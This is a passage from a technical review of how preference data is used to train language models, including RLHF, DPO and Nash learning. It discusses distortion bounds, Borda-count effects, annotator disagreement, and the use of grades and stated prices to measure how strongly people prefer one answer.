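4. An algorithm that sees only this dataset must choose the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the worse model.

Their medical example works the same way. Model A is better overall because its medical correction is worth 100, while each of model B's two style improvements is worth only 0.2. If the correction were worth only 0.1, model B would be better by 0.3, but every comparison would have the same result, so collecting more comparisons would not distinguish the two cases.

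A network large enough to treat every prompt separately would still face such trade-offs under the usual penalty. As Whitfill and Slocum note, the penalty is equivalent to a limit, shared by all prompts, on how far the policy may move from its starting point. Suppose two prompts each have two answers that start out equally likely, with a utility gap of 4 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. With β = 1, the best policy gives the better answer 98% of the time on the first and 73% on the second. Scores with a gap of 2 on both prompts have the right order but produce 88% on each. The policy then moves about as far in total but gains less utility, because it changes too little on the prompt with the larger utility gap.

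GRPO can lose the size of a utility gap even when the reward model captures it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so a group of two answers gets advantages of +1 and −1 whether the gap is 100 or 0.2.

Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run to see whether training helps on some prompts at the expense of others. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than at the start. Training therefore made the policy's predictions worse on some prompts, but this doesn't prove that improvements elsewhere required it, since some labels may have been wrong and some changes may have been chance.

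### What perfect comparisons can cost

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, work out how much such mistakes can reduce utility. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering prompts, such as replying directly or checking each step. Further training changes which strategy the model uses for each prompt but doesn't add new ones. The model can't match every prompt to its ideal strategy, because there are far more prompts than it can distinguish.

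Zhao and colleagues consider training algorithms that can compare any two strategies on any prompt, any number of times, with every comparison correct. They prove that, for every pretrained model and every such algorithm, the trained model does badly for some set of utilities. The distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the algorithm achieves, grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

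A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. A model that can't tell prompts apart must choose one of 100 strategies and use it for all of them. The prompts fall into ten equal groups, and each group has a different best strategy. In nine groups, all the strategies work almost equally well, with a utility of about 0.01 each. In the tenth, the best strategy has a utility of 1 and the others are worth almost nothing. Using that strategy everywhere gives an average utility of 0.109. But the comparisons don't reveal which group has the high utility, so an algorithm can do no better than pick one of the ten winning strategies at random. Its average utility is 0.019, worse by a factor of nearly 6. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the factor is about 51.

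Zhao and colleagues compare training to an election. The prompts are the voters, the strategies are the candidates, and a strategy's rank on a prompt is its place on that voter's ballot. Ballots don't record how much each voter has at stake. A model that can tell some prompts apart resembles an election with several districts, each with its own winner. The theorem still applies to such a model, because when prompts are numerous enough, one can group them so that any model that training could produce handles all the groups in nearly the same way, and then give each group a different ideal strategy.

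Elections of this kind tend to reject compromise candidates. In one version of Zhao and colleagues' example, a model has to use the same strategy for three prompts:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C is the best choice overall, but it isn't the best on any single prompt. Standard RLHF in this setting is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival it beats on each ballot. Strategy A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training would favour A, which fails completely on the third prompt.

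Zhao and colleagues argue that careful reasoning is a compromise strategy, because frequent backtracking, where a model stops to check and redo its work, wastes effort on easy problems but avoids failures on hard ones. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro model to pick the better one. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, whether it received detailed instructions or a single short request. But requiring both answers to be correct excluded the cases where backtracking should win because it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can penalise backtracking when it makes no difference to the answer, but not that backtracking would lose in an ordinary preference dataset.

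Random errors by annotators could reveal how large each preference is if their choices followed the usual logistic curve. Zhao and colleagues show how much depends on that assumption by considering a different rule, in which the chance of choosing an answer equals its utility divided by the sum of both utilities. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 then give the same 75% win rate as 0.009 and 0.003, so the data reveal the ratio of utilities within a prompt but not which prompts matter. Under this rule, and without the restriction that each prompt's utilities add up to 1, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

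### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems prove that any algorithm will make a bad choice for some utilities, but not that such utilities are common. Whitfill and Slocum's data suggest that the order is often enough when few prompts are involved. They used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. DPO favoured the preferred model in 83% of 401 trials. A method that also used annotators' statements of how much better each answer was did so in 90%, and the two methods disagreed in only 48 trials. A real training run involves many more prompts, and it isn't clear whether the difference between the methods would grow or shrink.

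The theorems also allow any preferences, including those of a developer who cares less about medical errors than about style. Real developers can rule out some of these preferences, and even a rough limit on how much more one improvement matters than another can help. If no improvement matters more than k times as much as any other, a model that wins more than k/(k + 1) of the prompts must be better overall. With k = 2, it needs to win more than two thirds. But in the medical example, one improvement matters 500 times as much as another, so a model would need to win more than 99.8% of the prompts before its wins alone showed that it was better overall.

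Developers can also build their knowledge into the instructions. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to call a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the medical example, this would remove model B's two wins and leave model A's one. They warn that this approach works only for a narrow set of problems, such as those where an answer either succeeds or fails. Asking annotators to reward backtracking would also help, but only if the developer already knows that backtracking is useful. A more general remedy is to collect a few judgments of the size of preferences. Zhao and colleagues cite a result showing that distortion stays below a fixed limit if the number of these judgments is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

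Both proofs also assume that annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts, such as those that Sun and colleagues tested, can sometimes show which of two gaps is larger. If people rank a dangerous medical answer below a clumsy poem, and a polished version of the poem below an accurate medical answer, then the gap between the medical answers must be larger than the gap between the poems. This inference works only if annotators judge answers to both prompts on a common scale. An annotator who judges each answer relative to its own prompt might rank the polished poem above the accurate medical answer, and the inference would fail.

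One could ask the developer more directly whether they would rather have the medical correction or both improvements in style. This is a choice between two whole models, and the developer can make it without putting a number on how much better either one is. In Whitfill and Slocum's two-prompt proof, one such choice would be enough to tell the two developers apart. With more prompts, a series of these choices could narrow down the relative stakes, much as choices between answers with different features can reveal how much each feature matters. However, annotators have to understand every difference between the models. This is manageable with three prompts, but Whitfill and Slocum estimate that choosing between two complete chatbots, such as GPT-4o and Grok 3, might take an annotator weeks.

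## When the people giving feedback disagree

The problems so far arise even when one developer's values define what counts as a better answer. Annotators also want different things. Even if every label is right for the person who gave it, the majority can favour an answer that makes people worse off on average, as with the three people who valued a change at +1, +1 and −10.

Aouad and colleagues show this with two types of people. Suppose an assistant stops including allergy warnings in its recipes. For 70% of users, the shorter recipes are worth 1 unit of utility more than the old ones. For the other 30%, who cook for someone with an allergy, they are worth 10 units less. The average change in utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so users are worse off on average. But if everyone votes for the recipes they prefer, the shorter ones win 70% of comparisons.

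If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the 70% pick the shorter recipes 73% of the time and the other 30% almost never do. The shorter recipes then win 51% of comparisons, and a reward model scores them about 0.05 higher. Raising the loss to the 30% from 10 to 1,000 leaves the win rate at 51%, because they already reject the shorter recipes nearly every time.

Noise in the majority's choices helps the minority here. If the shorter recipes were worth less than about 0.92 to the 70%, that group's choices would be noisy enough for the old recipes to win. Noise therefore lets strength of feeling affect the count, but nobody's influence can exceed one full vote.

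Any rule that follows the majority makes the same mistake. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, would always give the shorter recipes. A cleverer analysis of the same labels wouldn't help, because the win rate would also be 51% if everyone preferred the shorter recipes by 0.05. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that anonymous comparisons can't always reveal how options rank by average utility. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota) finds that such labels do identify the overall direction of people's choices, but this is the direction the majority prefers.

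### How standard reward fitting weighs people

Reward fitting also gives some people more influence than others, relative to how much they care. Aouad and colleagues calculate this influence for the case where utility is a weighted sum of features and the differences between answers follow a bell curve. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of everyone's weights, with each person counted in proportion to the variance of their choices. That variance is p × (1 − p) for someone who picks an answer with probability p, so it is 0.25 for a person who chooses at random and 0.02 for one who picks the same answer 98% of the time.

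Suppose a typical utility gap between two answers is 1 for one person and 4 for another. Averaged over many pairs, the second person's choices have less than half the variance of the first person's, so preferences that are four times as strong have only about 1.8 times the influence. The formula in Aouad and colleagues' paper implies that as the second person's preferences grow stronger, that person's influence levels off at about 1.9 times the first person's. This is milder than the paper's claim that the people with the firmest preferences are ignored in the limit.

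This weighting can bias the result even when disagreement is balanced. In a variant of another example from the paper, half of users value each point of accuracy at 2 and each joke at −1. The other half don't care about accuracy and value each joke at 1. On average, a point of accuracy is worth 1 and a joke is worth nothing. Standard reward fitting would give jokes about 23% of the weight it gives accuracy, because the people who like jokes have weaker preferences overall and so count for more than they should.

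### Counting only the direction

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy, the Sign Estimator, which changes only the loss used to train the reward model. The usual loss depends on the size of each score gap, so training fits the gaps to the win rates. The Sign Estimator instead counts the labels that contradict the order of the scores, regardless of how large the gaps are.

In the example with jokes, choosing the scores that contradict the fewest labels gives the right weights. An answer with one more point of accuracy wins 61% of comparisons if it also has three more jokes, and 52% if it has three fewer. If two answers are equally accurate, each wins half the time however many jokes they contain. Those scores therefore depend only on accuracy.

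The general proof compares two answers, A and B:

1. Let t be the average utility gap between A and B. Each person's own gap is t + e, where e is that person's deviation from the average.
2. A's win rate is the average of the Bradley-Terry probability over everyone's gap, and it rises as t rises.
3. Suppose that t is zero and that deviations of e and −e are equally common. Someone with a gap of e picks A exactly as often as someone with a gap of −e picks B, so A wins half the time.
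4. A therefore wins more than half the time if t is positive and less than half if t is negative. The majority sign equals the average sign.

Scores that rank items by average utility then agree with the majority on every pair, so no other scores can contradict fewer labels. Any scores that contradict equally few must rank the two items in each pair in the data the same way.

The proof requires the gaps between answers to be symmetric around their average. Aouad and colleagues assume only that each answer's utilities are symmetric, which doesn't guarantee symmetric gaps. Suppose three equal groups value A at 1, 4 and 7, and value B at 3.5, 6.5 and 0.5. Each answer's utilities are symmetric around their average, and A is better by 0.5 on average. But the gaps (A minus B) are −2.5, −2.5 and 6.5, so A wins only 38% of comparisons. Their theorem for weighted sums of features avoids this problem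 by assuming that people's whole sets of weights vary symmetrically, which makes the gaps symmetric too.

Economists often make this assumption when they model consumers' choices, usually by supposing that people's weights follow a bell curve. It is plausible for matters of taste, such as how formal an answer should be, but much less plausible when a change mildly benefits most people and seriously harms a few. In the recipe example the gaps are heavily skewed, and the Sign Estimator would favour the shorter recipes, as standard reward fitting does. A developer with only anonymous labels can't check the assumption, because a symmetric population could have produced the same win rate.

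Learning the average direction this way also takes more data than estimating an ordinary average. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons instead of four. Estimating how preferences vary across the whole population is far slower. With d features, the error shrinks at a rate like n^(−1/d), so halving it with ten features would take about a thousand times as many comparisons.

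Finding the scores that contradict the fewest labels is computationally very hard in general. A network also can't learn from a count of contradicted labels, because a tiny change to its weights usually leaves the count the same. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the sudden jump between right and wrong with a smooth curve, which they make steeper as training goes on.

### Tests with simulated people

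To measure errors in an average utility, researchers have to know the true average. Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to about 500 interview questions. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini a summary of each person's answers and asked how likely that person would be to prefer each reply in a pair, for 43,834 pairs. From these probabilities they estimated each twin's weights on 2,880 features, and they treated the average of the 200 sets of weights as the truth.

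They then trained reward models on comparisons drawn from randomly chosen twins. The angle between the learned and true average weights was 63° with standard reward fitting and 42° with the Sign Estimator. The share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the true average fell from 11.6% to 8.2%. The twins' preferences weren't constructed to be symmetric, so the method can help even when its symmetry assumption holds only roughly.

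The Sign Estimator also did better than a method that tracks which labels came from the same person, sorts people into groups and fits a reward model to each. That method improved on standard fitting with two groups but got worse with three or five.

When the researchers multiplied the variance between twins by 12, the angles rose to 74° and 50°, and the disagreement rates to 18.2% and 11.2%. The larger variance added only 11° to the error of standard fitting, so limited data may account for much of the original 63°. The twins also resembled one another. For a random pair and a random prompt, their probabilities of preferring a reply differed by 10 percentage points on average. Real people may disagree more, and in more lopsided ways.

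The angles are large compared with the disagreement rates. If the answers in a pair were equally likely to differ in any direction, an error of 42° would put 23% of pairs in the wrong order. The observed rate was 8%, probably because the answers mostly differed in ways that the reward model had learned well. The reward model could order more pairs wrongly if a policy moved towards other kinds of answers.

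The version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds tests on real human-feedback datasets. Aouad and colleagues report that the Sign Estimator predicted people's preferences more accurately than standard fitting and several methods that model different groups of users. These tests show that the method works on real labels, but not that it recovers average utility, because no such dataset records it.

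In the talk *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity*, Farias (2026) described this work's estimator as a new use of one by the econometrician Charles Manski, and said that it also recovers the result of Nash learning. This makes sense under symmetry, because the answer with the highest average utility then beats every other answer in a majority of comparisons, so an unpenalised Nash policy would always choose it.

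### Scores that count wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that standard reward fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, the share of comparisons that an answer wins against opponents drawn at random from the dataset. This is because a fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts the right overall share of wins for each answer, and a higher score means a higher predicted share against the same opponents. The scores therefore rank the answers in the same order as their win shares. Shirali and colleagues prove the same for the rewards implied by DPO.

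If everyone has the same utilities, the Borda count puts answers in the right order. If people disagree, the order can depend on which answers the developer happened to include. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people:

| Answer | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second answer has the highest average utility. It also has the highest Borda count if the third answer makes up 2% of the answers drawn for comparison and the other two share the rest equally. If the third answer's share rises to 4%, the first answer has the highest Borda count instead, because it beats the third answer more often than the second answer does. This happens even though everyone's preferences stay the same, and collecting unlimited data would not prevent it.

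The Borda count can also favour a mediocre answer. In another of their examples, one type of person values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type values them at 0, 1 and 4, and a third type at 0, 1 and 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and the medium one has 1, but the medium one beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it comes first in the Borda count. The majority sign is wrong here too, so neither the Sign Estimator nor Nash learning would correct the error.

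Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from how often each group chose each response. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, but "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, even though every group ranked it second or third. A moderate shift in how often each response appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner.

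### How much average utility can be lost

These examples show that mistakes happen, but not how bad they can get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the one achieved. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume Bradley-Terry choices, with each utility gap multiplied by a number k that describes how sharply people's choices track utility. They prove that if each person judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

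(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

For large k this is about k/2. An example with k = 10 shows why. About 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The first group chooses the special answer nearly every time, while the second chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, so every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special answer has an average utility of 0.048 and the others have 0.0095, a ratio of about 5. No method can identify the special answer from these comparisons, and with many answers a random pick will almost always miss it.

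Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, even when the policy must stay near its starting point. RLHF's guarantee is worse. When the policy can move freely, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at most the square of the minimum, and for large k it is at least about k, which is twice the minimum.

| k | Correct choices when the gap is 1 | Minimum distortion (achieved by Nash learning) | Upper limit for RLHF |
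|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

When training can't move the policy far from its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k. Suppose again that k is 10 and nearly everyone values answer A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. Two people in 10,000 value B at 1 and the others at 0. If almost all comparisons involve C, A and B both nearly always lose, but B wins slightly more often because of its few supporters. The reward model then scores B above A, although A's average utility is 500 times as high. This does no harm if the policy can move to giving C, but if it hardly ever gives C at the start and training can't move it far, it will mostly give B.

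Gölz and colleagues' example relies on a dataset whose answers are very different from the starting policy's. They don't know whether RLHF can do this badly when annotators compare answers drawn from the starting policy, a common way to collect data. If the dataset also pairs answers unevenly, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for a given k.

With only two options, picking the majority's choice meets the best guarantee, according to *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026). In the recipe example, dividing the utilities by 10 puts them on the 0-to-1 scale, with k = 10. The old recipes then have an average utility of 0.3 and the shorter ones 0.07. The ratio is 4.3, close to the guarantee's limit of 5.

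The minimum distortion grows with k because more consistent choices reveal less about how strongly people prefer one option to another. If people never made mistakes, k would be infinite and so would the minimum distortion. Extra information about each person can lower it. For example, response times let a developer find what is best on average under the assumptions of *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026). *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2024) shows that preferences among three options can reveal differences between people that a single two-way comparison from each person can't.

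### Different answers for different groups

A single policy for everyone has to average over people who want different things. But a chatbot often has information about its user from custom instructions or earlier conversations, and could tailor its answers to that user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the analysis to this case in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*.

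If no user belongs to more than one group, a developer can run Nash learning separately for each group. Overlapping groups are harder, because a user who is both a parent and a coffee expert still gets one policy. A developer could treat every combination of characteristics as its own group, but ten characteristics could produce more than a thousand groups, with little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues' method keeps one policy for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for their groups. Each comparison a user makes updates all of those policies.

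Given enough data, the method achieves the minimum distortion of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the policy is allowed to move far enough to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured the results on other people's ratings. Across six overlapping groups, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 when the four coffees were served equally often with no training. Training one policy for everyone raised average utility but left some groups worse off than no training would have. In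 a second test, a language model rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen characters. The worst-served group's average distortion was 1.07 with their method, 1.36 with Nash learning, and 1.74 with no training.

In both tests, people's simulated choices followed their ratings without noise, so the theory guaranteed nothing. With k = 4, the coffee results were similar, at 1.09 for the groupwise method and 1.27 for Nash learning. The guaranteed limit for k = 4 is 2.07, so even Nash learning's single policy did much better than the worst case. However, the researchers had picked some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, and choosing among four coffees is far simpler than training a language model.

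### Adding up different people's utilities

An average utility makes sense only if a gain of 1 means the same for one person as for another. We can't tell from people's choices whether it does. Doubling all of one person's utilities would leave their preferences unchanged, even between gambles, but would double their weight in the average. If the allergic minority's loss of 10 were really a loss of 2 on the majority's scale, the average effect of the shorter recipes would be 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1, and the majority would be right.

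The usual defence of averaging is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, the theorem makes three main assumptions. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms and treat people symmetrically. Society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities, which gives the same order as the average.

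The theorem rules out many other ways of combining preferences, but it doesn't provide a way to measure two people's utilities on the same scale, which is needed to treat people symmetrically. Aouad and colleagues also note that their own utilities are for definite outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's are for gambles.

Shirali and colleagues give a different argument for averaging. Comparisons can reveal the gaps between one person's utilities but not their zero point, so a sensible rule shouldn't depend on where zero is. Suppose one person values A at 1 and B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 2. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person ranks A and B equally. If we add 5 to both of the first person's utilities, the rule picks B, but if we add 5 to the second person's instead, it picks A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum avoids this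 problem. They favour equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

Some researchers prefer a different aim. For example, Kim et al. (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, design a policy that represents groups in proportion to their size, so a group's influence depends on how many people it contains, not on how strongly they feel.

The models in this section put people on a common scale by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy at a given utility gap. A gap of 1 means that someone chooses the answer they prefer 73% of the time. A person who chooses more consistently than another therefore counts as having stronger preferences, even if both care equally and the first just reads more carefully. This affects the experiment with digital twins, because the researchers inferred each twin's utilities from its choice probabilities. If consistency partly reflects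 temperament or careful reading, some of the apparent bias against people with strong preferences may be a reasonable correction.

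## Asking people how much better one answer is

Win rates depend on both how strongly people prefer an answer and how carefully they read, and don't separate the two. A developer could instead ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is, or infer it from how quickly they choose. Both add information that ordinary comparisons lack, but each has its own distortions.

### Scores and grades

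A numerical score rates one answer at a time, and the difference between two scores shows how much better one answer is.

People use scales differently, though. One annotator may give a 5 to any decent answer, while another almost never gives one. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) also notes that annotators tend to pick the middle of the scale and that the order in which answers appear affects ratings. Even a consistent annotator may not use equal steps, so an improvement from 1 to 2 may matter more than one from 4 to 5.

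Graded labels add a strength to a comparison, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". An annotator's general generosity matters less here because it affects both answers. But two annotators may use different grades for the same difference, such as "better" and "slightly better". The top grade also has no upper limit, so an annotator could use it both for a reply that answers the question instead of dodging it and for one that avoids a fatal medical error.

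Developers have sometimes collected grades and then thrown away most of the information. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades, treated the top two as identical and discarded comparisons with the other two. Other developers chose numbers for the grades by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three such schemes: demanding a larger score gap for a stronger grade, multiplying the loss by 3, 2 or 1, and treating the grades as win probabilities, such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%.

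### How ties and finer grades reduce noise

Liu and colleagues define a grade by the share of people who would prefer the answer. In their proposed instructions, "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer it. They assume that annotators' labels average out to the true share, whichever set of labels the annotators are given.

Suppose that 75% of people prefer answer A. If annotators can only pick a winner, 75% of the labels are 1 and 25% are 0, so their variance is 0.19. If annotators can also call a tie, worth 0.5, the labels could be half ties and half wins for A. The average is still 0.75, but the variance is only 0.06, so a third as many labels are enough to estimate the share with the same precision. If they can also say "slightly better", worth 0.75, everyone might choose it, and the variance would be zero. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that replacing win-or-lose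 labels with finer ones never makes it easier for a reward model to fit noise, and can make it harder.

Ties matter because many pairs of answers are close in quality. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report in *DPL* that GPT-4 rated about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, as equal. An annotator who has to pick a winner for such a pair adds a random label to the data.

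Liu and colleagues tested this with labels simulated by a large reward model. They trained two smaller reward models on these labels and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark with different data:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Win or lose | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

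Most of the improvement came from allowing ties. On new pairs from the training dataset, all versions were within about half a percentage point of one another. The simulated labels satisfied the averaging assumption by design, but real annotators' labels may not.

In a second test, the researchers kept the number of pairs at 32,768 but made a quarter of them ties. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed for the Llama model and rose by 1.7 points for the Gemma model. The predicted probabilities improved far more. The average loss, measured against the large reward model's probabilities, fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Without ties, the labels probably did too little to keep the models from exaggerating small gaps between answers. Accuracy doesn't measure this problem, but inflated gaps would affect a policy trained under a penalty.

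A grade defined this way still measures how much people agree, not how important the difference is, so correcting an obvious spelling mistake would earn the top grade. The percentage chosen for each grade also matters. For "slightly better", Liu and colleagues use 75% in their instructions and 80% in their experiment, while a plain-language summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these percentages correspond to utility gaps of 1.1, 1.4 and 0.4.

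### Learning the distance between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the distances from the data, using a statistical method called ordinal regression. The reward model predicts a score gap, and a set of learned thresholds divides the possible gaps into grades. The probability that an annotator gives a certain grade or a lower one is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(upper threshold of the grade − predicted gap)))

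Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1, "better" covers gaps from 1 to 3, and "significantly better" covers everything above 3. For a predicted gap of 2, the model gives "better" a probability of 46% and "significantly better" 27%. Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible, so the grades can cover ranges of different widths.

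The method uses the same thresholds for all annotators, so it doesn't correct for differences in how they use the scale. It may not determine the overall scale of the rewards either. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every predicted gap falls in the right interval, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They penalise large thresholds to prevent unlimited growth, so the strength of the penalty influences the size of the rewards. A developer can compensate by adjusting the optimisation pressure β.

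They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets of graded comparisons, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks. The best version of their method beat all three handmade schemes in seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. For example, with the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for the best handmade scheme. With Zephyr, another of the three models, it scored lower than the best handmade scheme on the same test, 76.8% against 80.7%.

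Those tests compare different ways of using grades. Only one test compares grades with plain comparisons, using ordinary Bradley-Terry training as the baseline. In that test, the Llama model made 282 errors on RewardBench when trained with grades and 433 with the baseline. The average score gap on wrongly ordered pairs also fell from 3.8 to 0.5, but this drop is hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds also holds down the scores, and the comparison doesn't adjust for scale.

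Rating each answer separately helped less in another experiment. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to preference data changed average scores on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size.

Afsharrad and colleagues also trained the Llama model on corrupted grades:

| Corruption | RewardBench accuracy |
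|---|---:|
| None | 84.3% |
| Every grade moved one step | 84.6% |
| 25% of grades replaced at random | 80.4% |
| 50% replaced at random | 75.7% |
| All replaced at random | 53.2% |

They describe the one-step moves as systematic errors that the thresholds absorb. But each grade was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors largely average out. An annotator who always overstates differences in style would cause a systematic error, which this experiment didn't test. Random replacement does more damage because it can reverse the direction of a preference. With seven possible grades, a random one favors the wrong answer three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the grades reverses about 11% of the directions, but accuracy on the second benchmark, RM-Bench, still didn't fall.

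### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum proved that ordinal labels can't settle trade-offs between prompts, so they wanted a unit that means the same thing on every prompt. They chose money, and asked annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. An improvement worth $5 then counts as much as five improvements worth $1 each, which grades can't guarantee.

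Five annotators put a price on how much better one answer was than the other in more than 25,000 pairs. In one pair, the user asked about common data structures, and the worse answer consisted only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The annotator priced the difference at 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative, and the annotator priced that difference at 0.13. The annotators estimated that stating a price made each pair take 6% to 10% longer.

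To train on these prices, Whitfill and Slocum replace DPO's loss with:

loss = (implied reward gap − stated price)²

DPO keeps widening the gap in favour of the winner, whereas this method, called CDPO, moves the gap towards the stated price, whether the gap is too small or too large. On pairs held back from training, CDPO's squared error in predicting prices was 56% lower than DPO's. The prices therefore contain information about the strength of preferences that DPO did not recover from wins and losses. But CDPO had trained on prices and DPO had not, and the researchers don't report how well a simple rule, such as predicting the same price for every winner, would have done.

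They also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution isn't logistic. This is weaker evidence, because the model assumes logistic noise in judging a single pair but doesn't restrict how utility gaps vary from pair to pair.

### Does training on prices produce better models?

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments. The first was the test with models that differed on only three prompts, in which CDPO and DPO disagreed in 48 trials. The reported percentages imply that the annotators preferred CDPO's choice in 32 of them, DPO's in 4 and neither in 12. This is strong support for prices in a very small setting. But the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller.

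The second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated preferences. CDPO used the exact reward gap between the two answers in each pair, while DPO used only which answer had the higher reward. CDPO's answers had 50% more reward on average, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. It gained most on pairs with large gaps. Real prices contain errors, so this result shows what could be achieved with nearly perfect information about the size of each gap.

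The third used the human prices and the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pairs ordered correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO ordered about as many pairs correctly as DPO but did better on the valuable ones. Overall, both methods were barely better than a coin flip, and the paper gives no margins of error for these results. The results depended heavily on β. With β ten times as high, DPO ordered 50% of pairs correctly and CDPO 65%, but when β was two and a half times lower, both ordered only 34% correctly. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods differed by less than half a percentage point.

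### What a stated price measures

People said what they would pay but didn't actually pay it. Whitfill and Slocum defend using these hypothetical payments by citing research in which stated and actual payments were broadly similar. If people overstated every price by the same factor, the developer could correct for it by adjusting β. But if they exaggerated more for medical accuracy than for style, because accuracy sounds more worthy, the relative sizes of their stated preferences would be wrong.

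Another problem is that prices depend on wealth. Two people may care equally about an improvement, yet the richer one offers $20 and the poorer one $2. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, which removes this difference but also removes any real difference in how much the two people care. This may be acceptable in their theory, since it concerns a single developer's preferences, but it doesn't solve the problem of putting different people's utilities on a common scale.

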